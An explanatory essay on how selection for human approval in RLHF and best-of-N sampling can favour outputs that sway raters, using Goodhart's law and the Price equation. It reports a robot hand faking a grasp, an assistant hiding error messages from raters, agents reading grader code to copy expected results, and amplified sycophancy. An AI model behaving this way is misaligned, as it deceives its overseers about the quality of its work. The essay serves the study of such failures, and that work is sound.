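# How selection for human approval can favour outputs that sway the rater

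## How human approval becomes a selection signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write down as a formula but easy to recognise, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip. A person, called the rater, picks the better of the system's outputs, and training makes similar outputs more frequent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work on simulated robots and Atari video games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on a broad range of written requests, producing InstructGPT. Their raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter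 GPT-3.

Raters supply approval, in the form of a ranking, a preference between two answers, or a thumbs-up. Developers want quality, meaning whatever the rating is supposed to measure, such as correctness or usefulness. Approval and quality mostly go together, or the method would not work. But an output can also gain approval by swaying the rater's judgment while being no better than the alternatives.

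### One prompt through the loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

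Training receives only the rater's choice. The second answer was correct, but it was also longer, more courteous and more careful-sounding. The rater may have chosen it because they knew the right name, or because they did not know it and went by the tone. The recorded choice would be the same in either case.

When a developer trains its own model, the competing answers usually come from that model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, chose them with a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors first wrote good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36.

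Reinforcement learning gets through far more outputs than people could ever read, so a second model takes the rater's place. This reward model receives a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that gives a score. To connect scores with choices they borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

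P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Suppose an untrained reward model scores the Zuma answer one point above the Ramaphosa answer, which the rater chose. The model then gives the rater's choice a probability of only 27%, so the training step raises the Ramaphosa answer's score and lowers the Zuma answer's. Over tens of thousands of prompts, the features that tend to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones come to raise the score.

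The data support treating a reward model's score as a prediction of what raters will choose. Liu and colleagues describe the quantity behind the score as the quality of the response, which is its interpretation in the statistical model, but this is a stronger claim than the data support. Only differences between scores matter in the formula (adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction), and the raters' choices are the only evidence used to set the scores. A reward model can predict those choices fairly well. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose choices had not been used in training, the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

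The last step changes the policy, which is the field's word for the model seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through this step on about 31,000 prompts, and the update used no human judgements of the answers it produced. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, because a policy that moves too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, refit the reward model and repeat the process, though most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from models at the earlier, imitative stage.

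Users, as well as contractors, can act as raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to the reward signals for one update. These users were rating answers to their own prompts, whereas contractors read other people's prompts and may misjudge what the writer wanted.

### Selection with no training at all

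Selection remains even without much of this machinery. In best-of-N sampling, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) credits to Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work, a developer draws N answers from a model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the user sees only the first. This process does not change the model or the distribution of answers it produces. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, and the selection has a lasting effect on the model.

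Best-of-N is a useful example because its selecting step simply picks the answer with the highest score. That step has no model of the rater and no plan, and it cannot compose an answer that the base policy (the model before selection) would never have given. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping the high scorers can be enough to make a rare scoring error common, and that the optimiser need not represent the weakness it exploits. The size of the effect depends on how often the base policy already produces the exploiting answer and on how many answers the developer draws. Wahi argues from definitions and small constructed distributions and reports no new experiments on language models, but the point needs little experimental support in the case of best-of-N.

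This point applies only to the filter, however. The model that wrote the N answers learned from an enormous amount of human text, much of it written to please or persuade somebody. The filter's simplicity is no evidence that the model is simple.

### Goodhart's law and the two links

The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides the ways this can happen into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

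Goodhart's law can apply at two points in RLHF, because approval stands in for quality and the reward model's score stands in for approval. Most of the measurements concern the second substitution. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes the best-known one, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models only. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

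The fall in that experiment came from small models failing to track a larger one. It could not have come from swayed human judgment, because no person took part. A perfect reward model would prevent that fall but would not fix the first link, because it would predict exactly which answers people approve of, including those they approve of for bad reasons. Better reward modelling is therefore not a general remedy for outputs that sway raters, and it can even reproduce their effect more accurately.

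### Why a rater is not a thermometer

Raters have to read an answer to judge it, and reading it can change the beliefs they judge it by. Suppose an answer confidently makes a false claim that the rater cannot check. The rater may come to believe the claim, and will then judge the answer using a belief that came from the answer itself.

Unlike ordinary rating errors, an influence tied to a feature of the output does not average out over many comparisons. Raters get tired and click the wrong button, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for that by assuming a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, whatever the clips contain. Errors of that sort average out because they favour no type of output. But if an assured tone wins a few extra comparisons in every hundred, the reward model will score assured outputs higher, and more data of the same kind will only make its estimate of that advantage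 more precise.

The preferences that raters report may also not be fixed. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people's preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and on how the comparison is framed, and that the reward model then compresses helpfulness, tone, length and taste into one number. Selection can act only on differences between outputs. The layout of the rating screen may alter the verdict, but it is the same for every answer, so selection cannot act on it. The relevant features are therefore those that sway the rater, meaning properties of the output that raise approval even when quality is held fixed. A clear layout that helps the reader understand the answer does not count, because it makes the answer better.

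### The hand in front of the ball

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post accompanying the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes the classic example, which involves no language. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watched video of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

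The post doesn't record step by step how the behaviour arose, but the published method suggests how it could have. The policy begins by acting at random. From time to time the system sends a rater two clips, each a second or two long, and the rater picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A reward predictor is fitted to these choices, and the policy is updated to maximise predicted reward. The hand presumably drifted between the camera and the object. On a flat screen this looked like progress, so the rater chose the clip, and the predictor began to score such positions highly. The policy then produced more of them, some of which looked more like a grasp than others.

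Training therefore selected for the appearance of a grasp from one camera position. Real grasps would also have earned approval, but hovering in the right place was presumably easier to stumble upon. The repair changed what the raters could see and left the learning method alone, which shows that the fault was in the raters' view. A companion post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), describes a failure of the other link. When human feedback stopped early, an agent playing Pong settled into hitting the ball back and forth forever, because the predictor overrated situations no person had commented on. More feedback is the natural fix for the Pong agent, but it would have reinforced the hand's error if the raters were still watching through the same camera.

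OpenAI writes that policies of this kind "trick the evaluators", which suggests intent, but a learned link between certain hand positions and high reward was enough to produce the behaviour. In the published method, the policy's only contact with the raters was the predicted reward, a number attached to what it observed and did. It had no information that a person was watching, or that the person saw the scene from one side and had trouble judging depth. It had not been trained on text about people.

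The hand is one example of a general problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a forerunner and studies raters who see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. The paper proves that standard RLHF then favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons. In its example, an assistant is installing software and one installation fails. If the error message appears on the screen, the rater values the session at −4, with +1 for the part that worked and −5 for the error. If the assistant has redirected error messages out of sight, the rater values the session at +1 despite the same failure. The theorem concerns the best policy under these assumptions and does not show how often real training produces that policy.

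Lang and colleagues set aside the case in which the system itself tells the rater how things went. That case is the ordinary one for a language model, since its answer is often all the rater has to go on. Unlike the hand, a language model has also learned from human writing, so we cannot simply assume that it is as ignorant of its audience as the hand is. Can selection alone find the features that sway a rater, using only the variation already present in a model's outputs? If so, is the result manipulation?

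## Telling influence on the rater from other failures of approval

Approval can diverge from quality even when no output has swayed a rater. A rater may click the wrong button, a reward model may have learned a false pattern, or training may have led the policy to produce a kind of answer that nobody ever compared. These faults have different remedies, so a developer who finds poor answers with high ratings has to identify the fault. Writers on AI safety usually start from four mechanisms that Scott Garrabrant proposed in a blog post. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple formal models of them.

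### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

In these models a regulator wants to maximise a goal, G, but can act only on a metric, M. In RLHF the developer is the regulator, quality is the goal and approval is the metric. MIRI's post on the paper illustrates the mechanisms with basketball, using height as the metric and skill as the goal in every example except the causal one, which reverses them.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The model is M = G + normal(μ, σ²), so the metric equals the goal plus a random error. Anyone who selects for a high M gets high values of both terms, and the chosen items turn out worse than their scores suggest. A random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who in MIRI's example stands only 6'3". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the loss. When goal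 and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution,

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If the goal and the noise vary equally, an answer ten points above average on the metric is, on average, five points above average on the goal. Under this model, the expected goal always rises with the metric, but by less. In their experiment, the gold score eventually fell while the metric kept climbing, which suggests that something besides simple noise was involved.

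Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained a reward model, the model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline in their gold scores.

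Causal Goodhart occurs only when somebody intervenes. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people play basketball well and take up the game in order to grow. The goal is height and the metric is basketball skill, but improving the skill doesn't make the person taller. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which a regulator can intervene: a shared cause of the goal and the metric, an intermediate variable through which the goal affects the metric, and the metric itself. They call intervention on the metric itself metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes the grades. The grades rise without anyone learning more, and they no longer carry information about learning.

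Adversarial Goodhart involves a second actor with its own aims, such as an aspiring professional who lies about his height. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the model, the regulator's incentive adds the metric, M, to the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds Y, another cause of M that the regulator had missed because it was invisible or had never varied, and changes Y to raise M. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this is itself a form of causal Goodhart that uses metric manipulation. A case can therefore have two labels, since "adversarial" identifies who broke the metric, while "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how it broke.

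### Two routes from an output to approval

Influence on the rater fits into this scheme once the rater is added to the causal graph. The output then affects approval by two routes. One runs through the output's quality, and the other runs through the rater's state, meaning what the rater believes and feels while judging. Good answers also win approval by affecting what the rater believes, so the second route stands only for the effect an output would still have on the verdict if its quality stayed the same. Many features affect approval by both routes. Extra length, for example, may supply a missing fact, and it may also impress a rater who only skims it.

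A developer who relies on ratings may have only the quality route in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant have a model for that oversight, which they call the ignored additional cause:

Metric ~ normal(X + Goal, σ²).

The metric varies randomly around the sum of the goal and another factor X, which here is influence on the rater's state. The type of failure depends on how X behaves. If its values follow the same distribution as the error the regulator already allowed for, the regressional loss grows. If they follow another distribution, the regulator's model is too simple and can fail at the extremes. If X is nonlinear, it brings a change of regime, as might happen if a little praise won raters over but a lot annoyed them.

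The second route changes the rater's own verdict, which distinguishes it from a fault in the reward model. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar-looking diagram of such a fault, in which length, bullet points and confident tone affect the reward model's estimate but not the person's true preference.

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about the causal graph. The mistake may concern which variables and arrows exist, how one variable depends on another, or how the random parts behave. On this account, a developer who has never thought about the rater's state has the structure wrong, while one who knows that raters like praise but underestimates how much they like it has the function wrong. This helps in deciding what to measure next, but it is less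 convincing as a complete theory, because Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart can occur without any misunderstanding. A developer may know exactly how flattery affects raters and still train on their ratings because nothing better is available.

### Filtering answers and changing their source

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "causal Goodhart" for cases in which the regulator intervenes. They say that when the regulator only selects, the same misunderstanding of the causal graph produces regressional or extremal failures. The term therefore does not straightforwardly fit outputs that sway the rater, even though these act on a cause of approval other than quality.

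Suppose a model answers one question a hundred times. Sixty answers sound confident, and 48 of those are correct. Forty sound hesitant, and 12 of those are correct, so 60% of all the answers are correct. A rater who cannot check the facts goes by tone. If best-of-N returns a confident answer, going by tone has raised the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%. Now suppose all hundred answers are rewritten in a confident tone. The rater approves of every one, but still only 60 are correct. The rewriting has fixed tone, an intermediate variable, at a single value, so tone no longer carries any information about correctness.

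Best-of-N resembles the picking rather than the rewriting, because it draws from a fixed distribution. Its failures therefore look regressional at modest N, and perhaps extremal when N is large enough to produce very unusual answers. Training is harder to classify in these terms.

Training can be called an intervention because it changes the process that generates the answers. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so if sounding sure earned approval on questions where the model had the right answer, it can start to sound sure on questions where it doesn't. The comparisons people made between the old model's answers are then no longer representative of the answers the model gives.

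The argument for calling it selection is better than it first appears. Manheim and Garrabrant count biological evolution as a form of selection pressure, although each generation there descends from the survivors of the last. The usual RLHF objective also has an exact solution that amounts to a soft filter. If training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the original policy, the best new policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

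old probability × e^(reward/β).

If reward depends only on tone, this formula raises the share of confident answers but does not change how often confident answers are correct. Confident answers to the example question would still be right 80% of the time.

A developer can test the two readings by taking the answers to a given question that have the feature and comparing how often they are correct before and after training. If the proportion stays the same, training has acted like a filter, and if it falls towards the success rate of answers in general, training has acted like the rewriting. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so a fall would be unsurprising wherever a model can produce the feature more easily than what it used to indicate. The question has to stay fixed because even a pure filter will select a confident error when the model produces nothing better.

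Published labels are a poor guide to whether a failure involves influence on the rater. Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to behave similarly in their data. In one failure that *The Compliance Gap* (2026) classes as "regressional", nine raters could not reliably tell from a model's text whether it had read files one at a time or in a batch. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) classes a model that has learned from RLHF to be agreeable as "adversarial", explaining that "the training signal itself acts as the adversary".

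### The developer's instrument or an agent

The adversarial label assumes an agent other than the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades. The act is the same whether the teacher is the regulator or an agent, but they explain in a footnote that these are different cases and that they are treating the teacher as the regulator.

A language model can be either the developer's instrument or an agent. If it is an instrument, the developer has set the tone of its answers, even if unwittingly, and the failure is causal. If it is an agent, the developer has offered it approval as an incentive, and it has found a cause of approval that the developer overlooked, which is the cobra effect.

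*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a well-developed economic model of the relationship between employer and employee to AI. In the model, an agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation rewards some of them more than the developer would want. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the model predicts sycophancy. But Wang and Huang assume only that the system behaves as if it were maximising this reward. Blind selection could produce the same behaviour, so a good fit between the model and a system's behaviour would not show that anything in the system has an aim.

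We should not expect a sharp line between instruments and agents. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, orders systems from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, which search explicitly through possible moves. He suspects that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. He also distinguishes selection, which tries many options and keeps the best, from control, which gets one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. He suggests that these may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. A chatbot can be analysed both ways, because during training an algorithm compares many of the chatbot's answers to a prompt, while in a live conversation the chatbot has one user and cannot take anything back.

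### Three questions to ask of a case

A developer can postpone the choice of label and first ask three things that experiments and records can answer:

1. Does changing the feature alone change approval?
2. Does selection filter outputs or alter their source?
3. Does the choice of output depend on information about the rater?

Testing a feature alone requires pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, and nobody can make such pairs perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer with one attribute changed, and acknowledges that the rewrites only approximate the ideal. *RATE* (2024) partly remedies this by rewriting each text twice and comparing the two rewrites. One test was of whether starting a text with a vowel affects its score. An original that started with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6 on a reward model. The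 first rewrite removed both the initial vowel and the typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and also scored −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference.

That test used a reward model, but the same design would work with people. A developer should run it on both, because a feature may change the reward model's scores without changing people's ratings, or the reverse. If the feature doesn't change people's ratings, it hasn't swayed them, even if something else has gone wrong.

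Records usually show whether selection only filtered a model's answers or changed the model itself. Best-of-N sampling filters the answers, while reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on the winning answers changes the model. Turning off a filter immediately restores the old distribution of answers, but a trained habit stays until further training removes it. If a feature does sway raters, filtering for it implies a regressional or extremal Goodhart failure, whereas a failure that comes from training can reasonably be called causal.

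Researchers can test whether a system's choice of output depends on the rater by keeping the task fixed and varying what the system can learn about the person, such as their stated opinions or grading instructions. If the outputs change accordingly, they depend on that information, but this does not prove that the system has beliefs about anyone. Without such dependence, there is little reason to use the label "adversarial", which also requires an aim that differs from the developer's.

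### Confident tone that once signalled correctness

People who know a subject tend to talk about it with more assurance, so a rater who gives weight to tone is using evidence that has often been reliable. If matched pairs show that raters prefer the more assured of two equally good answers, then tone sways them. Under best-of-N, this leads them to choose some confident errors, but they may still gain more than they lose, as in the example of the hundred answers. Training can do more harm because it can make a model sound assured where it lacks knowledge.

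None of this requires information about a particular rater. If a confident tone sways most people, a policy can use it with everyone, and this is at most causal influence. The classification would change if the model sounded more confident with people who had just said they knew nothing about the subject.

### A keyword that merely accompanies good answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) constructed a case in which a bias spreads although the rater does not favour it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to answer prompts containing "can you" either with good answers that kept mentioning "AI" or with unhelpful or harmful answers that did not. GPT-4.1, as the rater, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers kept the best and worst as a pair. Only the winner mentioned "AI"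 in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. Twenty people judged 1,000 of these prompts between them, with similar results (36.05% and 1.31%).

The researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's choices and optimised against it. They also used DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and ran variants to find out what caused the effect.

| Set-up | Answers with the keyword, before | After |
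|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or DPO on the engineered model | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best of 16 from the engineered model | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, with no trigger phrase | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best of 16, keyword answers only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on an ordinary Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 15.0% |

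Best-of-N made the keyword more common only when answers containing it were better than the others. Even without the trigger phrase, a filter alone brought the keyword into nearly every answer. A very high keyword rate therefore does not prove that training has altered the source.

The most informative result comes from changing only the keyword. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1, the rater, preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, while the trained reward model preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. The keyword tended to appear in better answers, and the reward model, which received only verdicts, learned to reward both the keyword and the quality. By this test, the failure arose between the rater and the reward model, so "influence on the rater" is the wrong description.

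When Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-N with four other, independent reward models, the keyword still became more common as N grew, even though all four gave it lower scores when content was matched. The engineered model tended to put the keyword in its good answers, so selecting good answers also selected the keyword. Its rate therefore rose without a favourable effect on any rater's judgment, human or machine. In the ordinary models in the table, by contrast, the keyword had no link to quality, and the original reward model's false preference for it was enough to raise its rate. Repeated rounds of fresh comparisons slowed the keyword's growth by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly.

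Despite the word "tampering", the mechanism requires no awareness of training, as Hahm and colleagues say. They engineered the link between keyword and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. The survey participants also judged whole answers, so we cannot tell from their choices whether they liked the keyword or the quality. This hardly matters for the word "AI", but it would matter more for some of the nine other biases that best-of-N amplified in the same study, such as populism, since a rater may well enjoy reading that ordinary people are morally superior to elites.

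### An agent that studies its grader

Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial Goodhart in their 2022 experiments because they thought the models were too weak for it. Agents can now do at least part of what Gao and colleagues had in mind. Belenky and colleagues trained a detector on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at command-line tasks. In some attempts, the agent read the source code of the program that would check its work and copied the expected results. The attempts that a version of the detector caught often contained commands searching for files with names like "check" or "verify". Typically, the agent inspected the checker before exploiting it.

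The output here depends on information about the grader, since different source code for the grader would have led to a different submission. That is the strongest reason to call the case adversarial. The evidence about the agents' aims is weaker, because the people who collected these attempts had added text to the prompts that encouraged hacking. The attempts show that agents can use knowledge of a grader, but they are less informative about whether agents would look for it unasked. The case also doesn't involve the kind of influence that matters for human approval, because a checking program has no beliefs or moods for a submission to alter.

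Gaming an evaluation and influencing the evaluator can coincide when the rater is human, because a persuasive answer changes the rater a little during the evaluation. For example, an agent might work out a person's politics from earlier messages and tailor its answers to suit. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to represent its evaluator as separate from the task, which would make such tailoring easier. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability, agents move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluator, but the boundary is less clear with human raters.

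## Calculating what selection does to a feature that sways raters

Selection can make a feature that sways raters more common without using any information about the raters. The feature only has to correlate with high scores among the answers the model already gives. Biologists have a formula for how far such a correlation shifts a trait, and it applies to language models almost unchanged.

### The Price equation

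George Price worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and came to evolutionary theory later. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, showed how to calculate the change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the general version:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is the amount of some trait in a parent, such as the size of its antlers. The parent's fitness, w, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the current one, so the average of w is always 1. Δz is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's, and E is an average over all parents. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission.

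The proof starts from the offspring's average, E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

For a language model, the "parents" are the possible answers to a prompt. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, and the first two flatter the user. After training, it gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, so w is 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Let z be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 otherwise. The average of w × z is 0.7 and the average of z was 0.5, so the covariance is 0.2, which equals the rise in flattery from 50% to 70%. The transmission term is zero because a flattering answer is still flattering after training.

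The equation follows from the definitions alone, and some critics think this makes it empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer who plans to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. It also shows when selection can change a trait's average, because the covariance equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait. If all the answers flatter equally, or if flattery has no association with success, selection does not change the average level of flattery.

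Price's first non-genetic example of selection was a university course. If students' chances of passing vary with IQ, and the course changes nobody's IQ, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, deliberately leaves preferences and decisions out of the definition of selection. It counts both a person choosing a book from a shelf and a chemist's recrystallisation, in which irregular crystals dissolve while well-formed ones grow. The same covariance can therefore come from a deliberate choice or from a process that involves no decisions, so a rise in flattery that fits the equation is not evidence for or against planning.

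### Traits that rise without swaying anyone

The covariance also does not show whether a feature causes approval or merely occurs alongside one that does. In Price's example, a prospector picks mineral samples for their visible gold. If silver tends to occur with gold, the chosen samples will also be rich in silver, even though the prospector never noticed it. In the last section's keyword experiment, the word "AI" behaved like the silver under best-of-N sampling.

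Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and show that it can produce something that looks like sycophancy. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that somebody had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then gave each model 512 new questions with wrong suggestions and measured how much its answers changed when the suggestion changed. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

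That experiment had no raters to sway. Following the suggestion coincided with being correct, and may have been easier for a weak model than doing the arithmetic. So a developer who sees agreement rise during training still needs the matched-pair test to find out whether agreement itself earns approval.

Soubki and colleagues also compared the measured change in sycophancy with the covariance from the Price equation, and the two stayed close throughout training. This is a useful check on their sampling but not a forecast, because they calculated w from the probabilities that the updated model gave to the old model's answers, which a developer can only know after the update. A forecast would need a rule that gives w in advance.

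### Using the reward as fitness

The last section's ideal solution to the RLHF objective supplies such a rule, since it multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. It is easier here to work with the tilt strength, t = 1/β, which is large when the penalty for leaving the old policy is weak. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, whose results follow, use the letter β for this quantity.)

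Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for any bounded feature of an answer, on any given prompt,

E_new(g) − E_base(g) = Cov_base(g, e^(t × r)) / Z.

An answer contains an amount g of the feature and receives reward r. If training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(t × r)/Z, where t sets the strength of selection, then the average of g changes by E_new[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(t × r)/Z). E_base and Cov_base are the average and covariance over the base policy's answers, E_new is the average over the trained policy's answers, and Z is E_base[e^(t × r)]. The covariance is the selection term of the Price equation, with e^(t × r)/Z as each answer's fitness. A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with fitness, whatever the reason for the association.

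The result is easier to use when the feature is either present or absent. If a share p of the base policy's answers have it, then

p_new − p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(t × r) among answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average among answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no trait. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers have the feature, and it falls to 0.0475 when 5% have it and to zero when all or none do.

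When t is small, e^(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r, and the formula becomes

p_new − p ≈ t × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

Under weak optimisation, the feature spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. A developer can estimate it before training by sampling answers from the base policy, sorting them by whether they have the feature, and comparing the two groups' average scores.

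### From 5% to 51%

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to some prompt flatter the user. Every flattering answer scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and the tilt strength is 3. Each flattering answer then has its probability multiplied by e³, or about 20.1, before rescaling:

p_new = (0.05 × 20.1) / (0.05 × 20.1 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.51.

With a tilt strength of 3, flattery rises from one answer in 20 to about one in two. The share would be 12.5% with a strength of 1 and 89% with a strength of 5. The weak-optimisation formula predicts only 19% at a strength of 3, so it is reliable for the direction of a change but not for its size once optimisation is strong.

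In this example, 95% of the answers were free of flattery to begin with, but that gave little protection. Shapira and colleagues argue that a base policy confident in its own knowledge is almost immune to amplification, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Their argument is right when the tilt strength and the set of scores are fixed.

Only the product of the gap and the tilt strength matters here, so even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect if training applies a strong enough tilt. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference. If raters preferred the flattering answer only 55% of the time, the gap would be about 0.2, and a tilt strength of 3 would raise flattery from 5% to just 9%. A strength of 15 would raise it to 51%.

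Real training may start more slowly than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast how a model's behaviours will change during reinforcement learning, using the model's state before it begins. In its equation, the log-weight that a behaviour gains from each batch of training is proportional to its prevalence multiplied by its average advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds that of other answers to the same prompt. A behaviour found in 1% of answers therefore gains a tenth as much log-weight per batch as one found in 10% with the same advantage. Under the ideal solution, the odds of both would grow by the same factor. After fitting one learning constant to a single run, Beam's developers found that prevalence and advantage together forecast the outcome better than prevalence alone.

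### Best-of-N and a rater who sees little of the quality

Best-of-N sampling needs no idealised trainer, and its formula is exact as long as two answers never tie for the top score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average amount of a feature changes by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

An answer's rank, U, is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. To be returned, an answer must beat N − 1 others, and it beats each with probability U. Its chance of being returned is therefore its original probability multiplied by N × U^(N−1). With N = 16, this multiplier is about 13.8 for an answer at the 99th percentile, 3.3 at the 90th, and 1/2,048 at the 50th.

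A simple model of a rater shows what this does to quality. Let

approval = a × Q + b × M + noise.

Q is the answer's quality and M is the amount of the swaying feature in it. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights of Q and M in the rater's approval are a and b, and the noise is also normal, with standard deviation 0.5. A developer draws 16 answers and returns the one with the highest approval.

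The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. Since everything here is normal, each feature rises in proportion to its covariance with approval:

change in feature = 1.766 × Cov(feature, approval) / (standard deviation of approval).

If a = 1, b = 0.5, and Q and M are independent, the variance of approval is 1² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5, so its standard deviation is 1.22. The covariance of Q with approval is 1, so quality rises by 1.766/1.22, or 1.44. The covariance of M with approval is half that, so M rises by 0.72. The table gives this case and three others.

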